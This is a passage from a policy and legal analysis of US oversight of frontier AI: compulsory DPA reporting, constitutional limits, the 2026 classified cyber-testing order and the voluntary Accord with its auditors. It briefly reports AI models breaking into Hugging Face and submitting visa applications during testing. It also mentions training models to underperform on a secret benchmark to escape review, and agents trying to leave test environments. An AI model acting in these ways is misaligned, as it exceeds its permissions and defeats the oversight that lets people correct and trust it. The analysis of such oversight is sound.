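Developers might also argue that making them hand over trade secrets amounts to taking their property without compensation. A court rejected a similar claim by drug manufacturers in Oregon, where the agency may publish a trade secret if the public interest requires it. One of the judges reasoned that state law had long contained such an exception, so manufacturers could not reasonably expect absolute secrecy. The DPA's promise of secrecy also has an exception. A developer would have a better claim if the President published its secrets than if it sued because he might.

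### Inspecting records and data centres

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, places few limits on written demands for information. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), salt producers objected to filing reports that the Federal Trade Commission wanted so it could check whether they were obeying an earlier ruling. The Supreme Court sided with the Commission, holding that an agency may demand information without suspecting anyone of breaking the law, as long as the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant.

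A request for the dates, chip-hours and operation count of one training run would easily pass this test. A request for "all records concerning AI safety" might be too indefinite. If BIS demanded the model's weights, it would have to explain why it needed them to check a reported number.

Officials have much less freedom to carry out on-the-spot inspections. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand and made it a crime to refuse. The Court held that a business must normally have a chance to put its objections to a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty. Closely regulated industries are an exception, but the Court said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a junkyard. AI development is far less regulated than any of these.

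Section 705 authorises inspections of premises, but Congress cannot waive the Fourth Amendment. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant if an owner refused them entry, even though a statute authorised the inspection. Such a warrant is easier to get than one in a criminal case, because the inspectors can rely on a neutral plan for choosing which sites to visit.

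| What officials want | What they would probably need | The developer's chance to object |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers or copies of training logs | A relevant and reasonably specific demand | In court, before any penalty |
| Entry to a data centre | Consent or a warrant | It can refuse entry until officials have a warrant |
| A cloud company's own records of the chips it rented out | A demand to the cloud company | Perhaps none under the Fourth Amendment |

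The last row reflects a 1976 ruling that bank customers have no Fourth Amendment right to stop the government from obtaining the bank's records of their accounts. In 2018, the Supreme Court refused to extend that reasoning to long-term records of a mobile phone's location. A cloud company's bill for 20,000 chips looks much more like a bank record than a location record. A developer's files on the rented machines, such as model weights and training logs, probably have more protection than the bill.

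### Procedures that officials cannot skip

Section 709 of the DPA exempts regulations under the Act from the rulemaking provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, but still requires the agency to publish a draft rule, allow at least 30 days for comment, and respond to the comments in writing when it publishes the final rule. An agency can postpone the comment period for a temporary rule if "urgent and compelling circumstances" leave no time for it.

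If a developer announced an alarming new model, BIS could in principle impose temporary reporting within days. A permanent rule would take longer, and BIS would have to answer critics of compute thresholds. The exemption in section 709 does not cover the Administrative Procedure Act's chapter on judicial review, so a developer could still ask a court to set aside an arbitrary threshold. BIS would need a better reason for choosing 10^26 than its use in Biden's order, which treated the number as provisional.

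A survey sent to named companies is not a regulation, so section 709 would not apply to it, but the Paperwork Reduction Act might. Under that Act, an agency needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget, which is part of the President's own staff, before putting identical questions to ten or more people or companies. The agency normally has to invite comments for 60 days and then for another 30. Approved forms carry a control number, and the government cannot penalise anyone for ignoring a form without a valid one. A company can raise this defence at any stage, including in court.

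BIS estimated that "between zero and 15" companies were above its thresholds, so a reporting requirement might reach fewer than the Act's minimum of ten people. But writing to only nine developers may not avoid the Act, because the Office's regulations presume that questions addressed to all or most of an industry reach at least ten people, and they treat every reporting requirement in a generally applicable rule as doing so. The Act does not cover an investigation of one particular developer.

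None of this would stop a determined President, whose staff can approve a form quickly in an emergency, but it would catch officials who acted in a hurry. Courts have held that the defence does not excuse people from duties Congress itself imposed, such as filing a tax return, but Congress has imposed no duty to report AI models.

### Who could sue, and who would want to

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. A developer would have standing as soon as BIS ordered it to report, because answering takes work and wilful refusal is a crime. The developer would not normally have to break the rule before suing. It would have more trouble challenging an executive order that only told the Commerce Secretary to write a rule, because that order would not yet require the developer to do anything.

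A trade association can sue on its members' behalf, so individual companies don't have to sue in their own names. Industry groups brought the cases on drug prices, children's safety and climate disclosure. Outsiders would find it harder to sue. Legion LegalTech could plausibly claim that the June 2026 letter to Anthropic injured it, because it lost access to a model, but a customer loses nothing when its supplier files a report. People who think the government collects too little information generally cannot sue to make it collect more.

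Developers have good reasons not to sue over a reporting requirement. The paperwork is a trivial burden compared with the harm officials can do to a company they dislike, as Anthropic found in 2026. Anthropic did sue over its exclusion from federal business, but it had far more to lose in that case. A developer that sued to keep its safety tests from the government would also seem to be hiding something, and if it lost, it would help establish the power it was fighting.

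xAI's lawsuit in California shows that at least one developer will litigate over a fairly modest disclosure. But California's law makes companies publish information that competitors can read, so they have more reason to fight it than a confidential report to BIS. A federal reporting duty of doubtful legality could therefore last for years because every company it covered found it cheaper to comply.

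## What do the voluntary arrangements of 2026 ask for?

Apart from the June letter to Anthropic, the Trump administration has mostly relied on requests. These raise few of these legal problems because developers can refuse them. Under Executive Order 14409, developers can let the government test models that are unusually good at cyberattacks. In the Accord, six companies promised to set up safety controls and hire auditors. Neither arrangement includes regular reports on training runs, and the government has not published the threshold above which it wants access.

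### Section 3 of the order, step by step

Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Secretaries of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security 60 days to build the scheme. For a single model it would work like this:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, meaning a standard set of tests, for "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model", after consulting White House advisers and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency.
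3. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

The wording of the second step is slightly unclear. Officials must "determine the threshold", and the NSA's director makes "such a determination". Read literally, this means the director only sets the threshold, but commentators generally take it to mean that the director also decides whether each model meets it.

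The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although news reports often say they come before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 March 2027 and to everyone else on 1 April. The government's access could start on 30 January, two months before the public could use the model. The order does not make clear when the 30 days should start if the developer releases the model directly to the public.

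Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be taking part. The period was a compromise. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

The order provides no further step if testers find a model alarming. Officials could warn the developer or argue for a shorter list of partners, but they would need another law to stop the release.

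Early access for partners is one of the aims. In the same order, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". A model that can help attackers find flaws can also help defenders find the flaws they need to fix, so each week of delay hurts defenders too.

The 2026 order gives officials a different kind of information from what Biden wanted. BIS's abandoned rule would have produced written answers, often before training began. Officials can now run their own tests instead of relying on the developer's, which is an advantage. But they see only models that do well on cyber tests, and see them late. A model that was poor at hacking but could guide a novice through making a pathogen would fall outside the order's definition. The 2023 order would have covered it if the developer had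 used more than 10^26 operations to train it.

### No statute and no duty

Trump issued the order under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", the usual opening formula. He cited no statute on AI and, unlike Biden, did not invoke the DPA. The few statutes the order cites define national security computer systems or criminalize fraud and hacking.

That authority is enough to design tests and accept models that developers offer. But the order creates no duty to report, so developers don't have to tell the government that they are training a model, that a finished model exists, or how well the model can hack.

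Under clause 3(c), section 3 cannot be read as authority for a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer applies only to section 3, and a later clause preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws. Clause 3(c) did not prevent the Commerce Department from imposing its export licence requirement on Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

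The clause also does not mention reporting, so while the DPA remains in force, BIS could use it to send developers a compulsory survey without contradicting the clause. This would create a political problem, because it would annoy companies that had been told the scheme was voluntary.

The order gives developers no legal rights either. If the NSA never answers a developer's question about its model, or designates a model based on a faulty test, the developer cannot use the order to sue.

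*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the scheme as voluntary in form but points to the institutions it creates. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, went further in an interview for *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. She called the scheme a "soft compliance" system, in which a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

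### Earlier testing agreements

The government had tested unreleased models before. In August 2024 NIST announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave its AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary and had no compute threshold. The Trump administration kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

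The government also held less formal reviews in the summer of 2026. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that people expected the new framework to resemble these reviews.

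The main change is who runs the tests. NIST is a civilian agency, but the 2026 order gives the decision to an intelligence agency and leaves NIST's director a consulting role on behalf of the Commerce Secretary. Even that role was added after the May draft, which BGR notes did not include the Commerce Secretary in the consultation. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, objected that oversight should belong to a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

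### What officials finished by 1 August

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios's *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft.

The White House did not publish the framework. According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the benchmark and the threshold are classified but the framework is not. An official defended the decision by saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns* (2026), and does not appear to have come out since.

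On 4 August officials showed the framework to representatives of more than ten companies. Axios later reported that the representatives could not scan or photograph the document, so the companies are largely relying on memory.

People who attended have described some of the contents. According to Axios:

- The framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either of those conditions.
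- It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download.
- During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.
- Various officials carry out the review, not a single office.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

This definition differs from the order's. The order covers any model that passes a threshold on a cyber benchmark, whether or not its weights are public, while the framework seems to exempt open models however good they are at hacking. The two could be compatible if the framework only narrows which models officials ask to see, but nobody outside the process can check whether it does.

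The exemption for open models is hard to justify on security grounds. A developer can withdraw a closed model or add a filter to it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A test before release is therefore worth more for an open model. The exemption also leaves out the Chinese open models that worry Washington most, though their developers would have been unlikely to volunteer for tests by the NSA. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that some open-model companies are unhappy about being left out, because customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

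Asking for nearly finished models also has a drawback, because developers use their own models for months before release and things can go wrong in that time. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its models, including an unreleased one, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A review in the last month before release would have come too late to prevent this.

Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's staff, which would substantially restrict internal use. It could equally mean the government's staff, because the order requires that access be subject to protections against "insider risk", and those protections are for the developer's benefit.

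No official list of participants exists. Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. Both may be right if the companies agreed informally and signed nothing. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as participants. But a company can attend a briefing without submitting a model, and 高 says Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia favour open weights, which the framework does not cover.

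It is also unclear whom a developer should contact. 高 reports that the White House had put no single official in charge, and that the National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary were leading the work together.

### How to act on a threshold you cannot see

A developer cannot calculate whether its model passes a secret test. Axios quotes a source who summarised the definition as the government telling industry "you know what I mean".

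In practice, a large developer can estimate whether a new model is covered by running its own cyber tests and comparing the results with those of models the government has already reviewed. Suppose a developer scores its models from 0 to 100, and officials have told it that a model scoring 60 was not covered and one scoring 75 was. A new model that scores 85 is almost certainly covered, and one that scores 50 almost certainly isn't. The developer only needs to ask about models that score between 60 and 75, and each answer narrows that range. This works as long as the developer's tests measure roughly the same skills as the classified ones.

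The companies that submit the most models therefore gradually learn the secret by comparing answers, while a newcomer has no earlier answers to compare. A newcomer that missed the August meeting may also not know how to ask, what officials would do with its model or who else would see it. Semafor noted that companies without a briefing would face a complicated choice about whether to opt in.

A cautious developer should ask whenever it is in doubt. Asking takes some time and reveals to officials that the model exists, but staying silent about a model they later decide is dangerous could bring a letter like Anthropic's. The order allows developers to ask about models "under development", so they can ask before a model is finished. But an early answer may not last. Further training can make a model better at hacking, and officials can move the threshold, because the order directs them to "maintain"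 the benchmark as well as develop it. The order doesn't specify how long an answer remains good.

The government may also share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Under that wording, officials could tell every serious developer roughly where the threshold is, or tell them nothing.

### The case for secrecy and speed

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer that knew them could avoid review by training a model to do badly on those tasks while keeping most of its hacking skills. A published cyber test would also show foreign governments which techniques the NSA considers dangerous, and perhaps which software flaws it knows about.

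These reasons are weaker for the threshold itself, because stating that a model is covered if it can break into a certain type of network without help would reveal little. The reasons hardly apply to the framework, which covers things like confidentiality and the choice of partners. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants stricter federal rules, complained that "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had attacked Biden's order as overreach, called the new scheme a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Since both critics object to the secrecy, the White House probably needs a better defence than not wanting to publicise details.

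The case for a short review is stronger. The order's stated policy is to get the best and most secure technology into use rapidly. A long review delays hospitals and utilities that could use a model to repair their systems, and it gives developers a reason to stay out of a scheme they can leave at any time. A 30-day review that the main developers accept would be better than a 90-day review that no one joins.

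### One agency sets the test and marks it

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists policy proposal, Mingyan Liu focuses on the role of the NSA's director, who both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu argues that without an outside check, nobody with the right expertise can catch mistakes.

If the benchmark includes too many easy tasks, the NSA would designate harmless models and waste their developers' time. A dangerous model would go straight to release if the benchmark leaves out an important method of attack, and its developer would have an official answer that the model was not covered. The order requires the director to consult other officials, but they belong to the same administration and may lack the technical staff to repeat the tests.

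Liu's remedy is to bring in federally funded research and development centres. These are non-profit bodies that work for the government under long-term agreements, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The Defense Department would approve some of them as assessors, but federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to how the government approves cloud services for its own use.

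The centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and defence contracts, so they could assess models without making the benchmark public. Their agreements limit outside work, so they do not depend on money from developers. Liu accepts that another layer of assessment would take time and resources but thinks this is manageable. It would be less manageable if the assessor had to finish within the same 30 days.

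The larger weakness is that these centres would be independent of the developers but not of the government. Liu counts their existing relationships with the agencies that run the benchmark as an advantage, and those relationships would help them get started. But a laboratory that relies on the Defense Department for its income might hesitate to report that the NSA had designed a poor test. It would probably catch technical errors but be less willing to dispute a judgment its client cared about. Even so, its review would be clearly better than no second opinion.

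Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. This seems to be a sound and inexpensive proposal. Early access to a model that can find unknown flaws is valuable, but a regional bank cannot now find out how to qualify for it. Axios reported that it was not even clear whether foreign governments could be partners.

### What the six companies promised

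The Accord of 29 September is a separate arrangement, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft attended the August meeting but did not sign. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists xAI instead of its parent company, SpaceX, and calls the document the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

Published accounts describe four kinds of commitment:

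- Internal controls: each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and gives its oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into systems.
- Internal review: the company checks its own controls.
- External review: an independent outsider checks them too.
- Board oversight: an independent committee of the board reviews progress reports on the controls.

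Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026) emphasises that the controls are the companies' own. Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and called the agreement "morally binding". No one announced a way to enforce it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the agreement was only a start.

Published accounts of the Accord include no threshold. The Accord applies to named companies, whereas both executive orders apply to models based on how they were trained or what they can do. Naming companies avoids disputes over how to count training operations, and it may cover some open models that the August framework leaves out, since Meta and Nvidia are signatories. The disadvantage is that a company outside the six signatories could build an equally capable model without having made any commitments.

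The Accord also calls for controls on how a company's models behave inside its own systems, which the framework does not. These controls could reduce the risk of another Hugging Face incident because they would apply long before release.

But it does not appear to include a promise to report to the government. The closest thing to a reporting request in 2026 came from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told AI developers to report incidents and warned that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force was responding to an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during testing, a State Department spokesman told Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks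 questions*.

Officials receive an incident report only after a model has done something wrong, but a reporting threshold is meant to ensure they are informed beforehand. Incident reports are still useful, and they address a gap in the August framework, which Axios found had no process for companies to report incidents publicly. Without a statute, though, companies can only be asked to file them.

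### The December deadlines

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies and the White House announced a timetable. Stan (2026) lists the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company is to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
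| Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance with the Accord | 31 January 2027 |

The companies have four weeks to meet the first three, which is a short time to choose an auditor but not to announce a plan. The last is weaker than the others because the companies "committed" to the minimum standards but only "will aim" to have the committee meet, according to a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

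Each company hires its auditor a month before it has to have standards for the auditor to apply. The board committee could meet on 20 January, before the standards exist, and would then have little to review beyond the hiring of some staff and an auditor. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

The controls are meant to monitor how models behave "around critical areas" so that the models do not enter computer systems "in unexpected ways". In *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, a report on the Pakistani technology site Paktechstan, Faisal (2026) observes that nobody has defined the critical areas. Faisal also lists roadmaps on cybersecurity and biosecurity among the commitments for December. If that is right, the Accord covers biological risks that the cyber benchmark does not.

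### Whom does the auditor work for?

The companies will "hire" the auditors, which implies that they will choose and pay them. Published accounts do not mention a list of approved auditors, a required qualification or a government veto. A company could therefore pick a firm it expects to be lenient, and the firm would know that it might lose next year's contract if it wrote a harsh report.

Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, and Congress dealt with the resulting conflicts of interest in 2002, after the accounting scandal at Enron. It made a committee of the company's board, rather than its managers, responsible for hiring and paying the auditor. It also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and created a separate board to set auditing standards and inspect auditors' work. The Accord has a board committee, but published accounts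 do not say whether that committee appoints the auditor, and they describe nothing like the other two protections.

The consulting rule may matter soon. In November the accounting firm EY published a guide for directors, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), which encourages boards to oversee more actively. EY sells both audits and advice, and a firm that had helped a developer design its safety controls would be a poor choice to judge them.

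The auditor's job is not clear either. The White House says the internal team and the external auditor are both there "to monitor model safety". But monitoring is continuous work, such as watching what a company's AI agents do each day, and an audit is a judgment on whether that work is good enough. An auditor that did some of the monitoring would be judging its own work, which is Liu's complaint about the NSA.

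The only standards the commitments mention for auditors to measure the companies against are the companies' own. Suppose one developer requires a person to review every case in which an agent tries to leave its test environment, and another requires review of only one in a hundred. If both follow their own rules, both can receive a clean audit, and readers who saw only the results would think the two companies equally careful. A common minimum standard would prevent this, and the task force could write one without new law, but none of the published commitments calls for one.

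Published accounts also do not specify what an auditor may see. With only written policies and interviews, an auditor can confirm that a rule exists. The auditor needs logs of what the models did and records of how people responded to find out whether staff follow the rule, and may need to test the models to find out whether it works. Companies have reasons to resist, because the logs may contain trade secrets and customers' data, but confidentiality agreements can address most of those concerns. Classified information is a harder problem because an auditor without security clearance probably could not see the NSA's test results, even if they were the best evidence of what a model could do.

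It is also unclear from published accounts who receives the auditor's findings. The board committee is to review the company's own progress reports and presumably would also see the auditor's. The accounts don't mention sending the auditor's report to the task force or publishing even a summary. According to Faisal, the companies and the task force will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which would put another layer between an auditor and the government. If an auditor found that a developer's monitoring had missed a third of its agents' activity, only the developer might be told.

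Google has suggested an arrangement that would solve part of this problem. As 高 describes it, an independent body with industry backing and federal supervision would verify voluntary safety audits of frontier models. The body could give every auditor the same standard and notice when one was too lenient. It would need outside funding to be fully independent of the six companies. The commitments that the White House announced in December do not include such a body.

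## Have developers reported what governments asked for?

As far as anyone outside the government can tell, companies have mostly answered when officials asked specific questions and could force a reply. For AI developers, the main evidence is a 2024 government statement that companies had reported, which gave no names or numbers. Voluntary promises are easier to study because companies made them in public. By the end of 2024, the average company could show that it had kept about half of its promises to Biden's White House.

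### The survey of January 2024

BIS sent its compulsory survey to AI developers on Friday 26 January 2024. The following Monday, the White House said it had used the Defense Production Act to "compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report vital information", according to Norman-Diamond (2024) of Fox News. The White House counted this among the tasks that agencies had completed within 90 days of Biden's order, but BIS had only sent out the questions.

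Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". The survey could not have established that. Boak (2024) notes in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that developers had agreed on the categories of test but did not yet have to follow a common standard. One developer might have asked its model ten textbook questions about pathogens while another paid biologists to work with its model for a month, and both could have reported finding no serious risk.

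The best evidence that any developers answered the survey is the Commerce Department's October 2024 press release, *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI*. According to the release, developers "have notified the Department of Commerce" about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. This is probably true, because wilfully ignoring the survey was a crime and officials would have been foolish to invent replies that the companies could deny. But the release doesn't mention how many companies received the survey, how many answered, or whether any answers were incomplete.

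*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the permanent rule BIS proposed in the Federal Register that September, made special provision for companies that had "already submitted complete information via the survey". That wording leaves open the possibility that others had not. In 2025, after Trump had revoked Biden's order, BIS told the Office of Management and Budget in a supporting statement, *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, that it had conducted a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment". So two administrations have confirmed that the survey took place, but neither appears to have confirmed that any particular company filed a report.

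BIS typically finishes a survey report within 12 to 18 months and offers respondents a public version, but it does not appear to have published one on frontier AI. In the same month as the AI survey, BIS surveyed other companies about their use of older types of computer chip, and it published the number of respondents and percentages for their answers. It had a better reason to keep the AI results secret, because when only a few companies reply, even an average can reveal one company's confidential information. It could still have published how many companies it asked and how many replied.

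### Few models, if any, were above the threshold

Developers may have had few finished models to report. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the compute used to train AI models, estimated in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that the first model in its data above 10^26 operations was Grok-3. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the order. These are some of Epoch AI's estimates:

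| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated training operations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Before the revocation | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | Before | 3.8 × 10^25 | High precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | Before | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | After | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Grok-3 | xAI | After | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision |
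| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | After | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |

Gemini 1.0 Ultra has the highest estimated training compute of any model released while the order was in force, and that estimate is only half the reporting threshold.

These figures are rough. When developers publish the sizes of a model and its training data, Epoch AI can calculate the compute fairly well. Otherwise it often estimates compute from the model's test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large would be just enough to put Gemini 1.0 Ultra over the threshold. Epoch AI gives no figure for OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, and it cannot count models that developers never announced. But BIS, which had the survey replies, also thought virtually no model in use exceeded 10^26 operations.

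This makes the Commerce Department's press release slightly puzzling. If almost no finished model was above the threshold, the red-team results developers reported must have come mostly from smaller models or models still in training. Either BIS asked about more than the threshold required or developers volunteered more than they had to. Both would be mildly encouraging signs that developers were willing to report, though they probably found it easier to be open about models that everyone thought were fairly safe.

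Grok-3 would have been a better test. A cluster at the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at 40 per cent of its maximum speed, would need about 133 days to perform 4.6 × 10^26 operations, and a cluster twice as large would need about 67. xAI released the model less than six weeks after the revocation, so it had almost certainly started training while the order was in force. Biden's order covered planned and current training runs as well as finished models, so officials wanted reports on this sort of activity. Neither xAI nor the government appears to have said publicly whether BIS sent xAI the survey or xAI answered it.

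In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would be trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, or between 10 and 80 depending on assumptions about investment. By that projection, Trump revoked the order at about the time its main threshold would have started to matter.

### BIS's surveys of other industries

BIS has surveyed industries for more than 35 years, so its experience with other companies is some guide to what AI developers would do. In its 2025 statement, BIS assumed that it would send surveys to 28,000 companies a year and that 75 per cent would respond. BIS used the 75 per cent figure to calculate costs and did not measure it, but it shows that BIS does not expect every company to respond, even though the law requires them to.

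If the same rate applied to 15 AI developers, about four would fail to reply. I would not expect it to be that bad.

Those 28,000 companies include many small firms, and BIS budgets for only four full-time staff to run all its surveys. A staff that small cannot follow up on 7,000 missing forms, though it could easily call 15 well-known AI companies.

For a 2023 assessment of the American chip industry, BIS collected data from about 200 organisations that together made nearly all chip sales in the United States. The largest AI models come from only a few companies, so BIS could probably collect similarly complete data on them.

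Companies that reply to a government survey may still be unable to answer its questions. The survey of older chips, described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*, asked manufacturers whether their products contained chips made by Chinese-owned factories. Of the 97 companies that provided data, which had nearly $3 trillion in combined annual revenue, 38 per cent said their products contained some of these chips, 17 per cent said they sold products with none, and 44 per cent could not tell. Those that could not tell weren't necessarily being evasive. Many companies bought chips through distributors, and one explained that its suppliers sometimes refused to share details of their components.

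An AI developer should find it easier to report its training compute, because it runs the training itself or rents the machines. Questions about dangerous abilities are more like the question about Chinese chips. A developer could honestly reply that it doesn't know whether its model could copy itself to another computer, and BIS would learn very little from the completed form.

### The chip shortage of 2021

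The Commerce Department has also obtained information by threatening to use the Defense Production Act without using it. In 2021 a chip shortage was stopping production at car factories, and officials wanted to know where the bottlenecks were and whether anyone was hoarding chips. They met with companies for months, but many refused to share their data, according to Fortune (2021). In September, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo gave companies 45 days to fill in a voluntary questionnaire and warned that she might invoke the Act if they didn't.

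Companies had understandable reasons to hesitate. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents 80 large technology companies, told Northam (2021) of NPR that there were "outstanding questions" about how the government would protect and use the data. Raimondo called the chief executives of the major chipmakers in the two weeks before the deadline. On deadline day she told Bloomberg that all of them had promised to comply, though she had not yet seen their submissions.

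The Commerce Department later reported that more than 150 companies had responded, including "nearly all the major semiconductor producers". If every major producer had promised Raimondo a response, one or two may have broken that promise. Even so, this was a large improvement on months of refusals. The threat was probably the main reason, although the telephone calls must have helped.

A Commerce Secretary could try the same approach with AI developers today. It would work less well if the Act lapsed on 11 December, because companies would know the Secretary might have no power to carry out the threat.

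### The 2023 promises to the White House

Biden began collecting voluntary commitments from AI companies before he signed his 2023 order. Fifteen companies signed up in 2023 and Apple joined in July 2024. The eight commitments included testing their models, sharing information about risks with governments, and protecting unreleased model weights. Trump did not cancel these commitments when he revoked the order.

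In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests to check how well the 16 companies had kept them. One test was whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company passed a test only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

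Two of the researchers scored every company separately on every test. They agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest. That rate is not very high for yes-or-no questions, since two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues mostly blame the vague wording of the commitments. For example, companies promised to work on "advancing privacy", and almost any technology company could point to some work of that kind.

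| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| The seven that signed in July 2023 | 69.0% |
| The eight that signed in September 2023 | 44.6% |
| Apple | 13.3% |
| All 16 | 53.3% |

OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3 per cent, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all scored above 70. So the companies most likely to exceed a reporting threshold did better than the rest. This may be because they took the commitments more seriously, but they also publish far more about their models.

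Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was about 17 per cent. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9 per cent, which is too high to fit its scores for individual companies.) They also scored poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34.4 per cent. This is stranger, because a company that wants people to claim a reward has good reason to publicise it.

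Some of the high scores mean less than they seem to. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92.2 per cent, but half the companies made no models that produce either, and most of those companies still got full marks. The study also has no record of what companies did before they signed, so it cannot show that the commitments changed anything.

### Why public scores cannot measure confidential reports

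One of the 30 tests was whether a company shared information with the government. OpenAI and Anthropic passed because they had publicly announced agreements that let the government's AI Safety Institute test their models, and the other 14 companies scored zero.

Yet during the period that Wang and colleagues studied, BIS was collecting answers to its compulsory survey, and the Commerce Department said developers had reported their test results, training plans and clusters. This doesn't contradict their findings, because BIS had promised to keep the answers secret and Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had made public. They acknowledge that a company may have kept a promise without publishing evidence of it.

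A public score measures how much a company discloses to everyone, which is worth knowing but is a poor guide to what it has told officials in confidence. A developer that sent BIS a complete and accurate report every quarter but published nothing would score zero on this test. A developer that announced a testing agreement would score a point, even if it gave testers the model too late for them to do anything useful with it.

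The problem will be worse for the 2026 arrangements. The government's cyber benchmark is classified, the framework is unpublished, and there is no official list of participants, so a researcher trying to repeat the study would have almost nothing to score.

### The Seoul commitments

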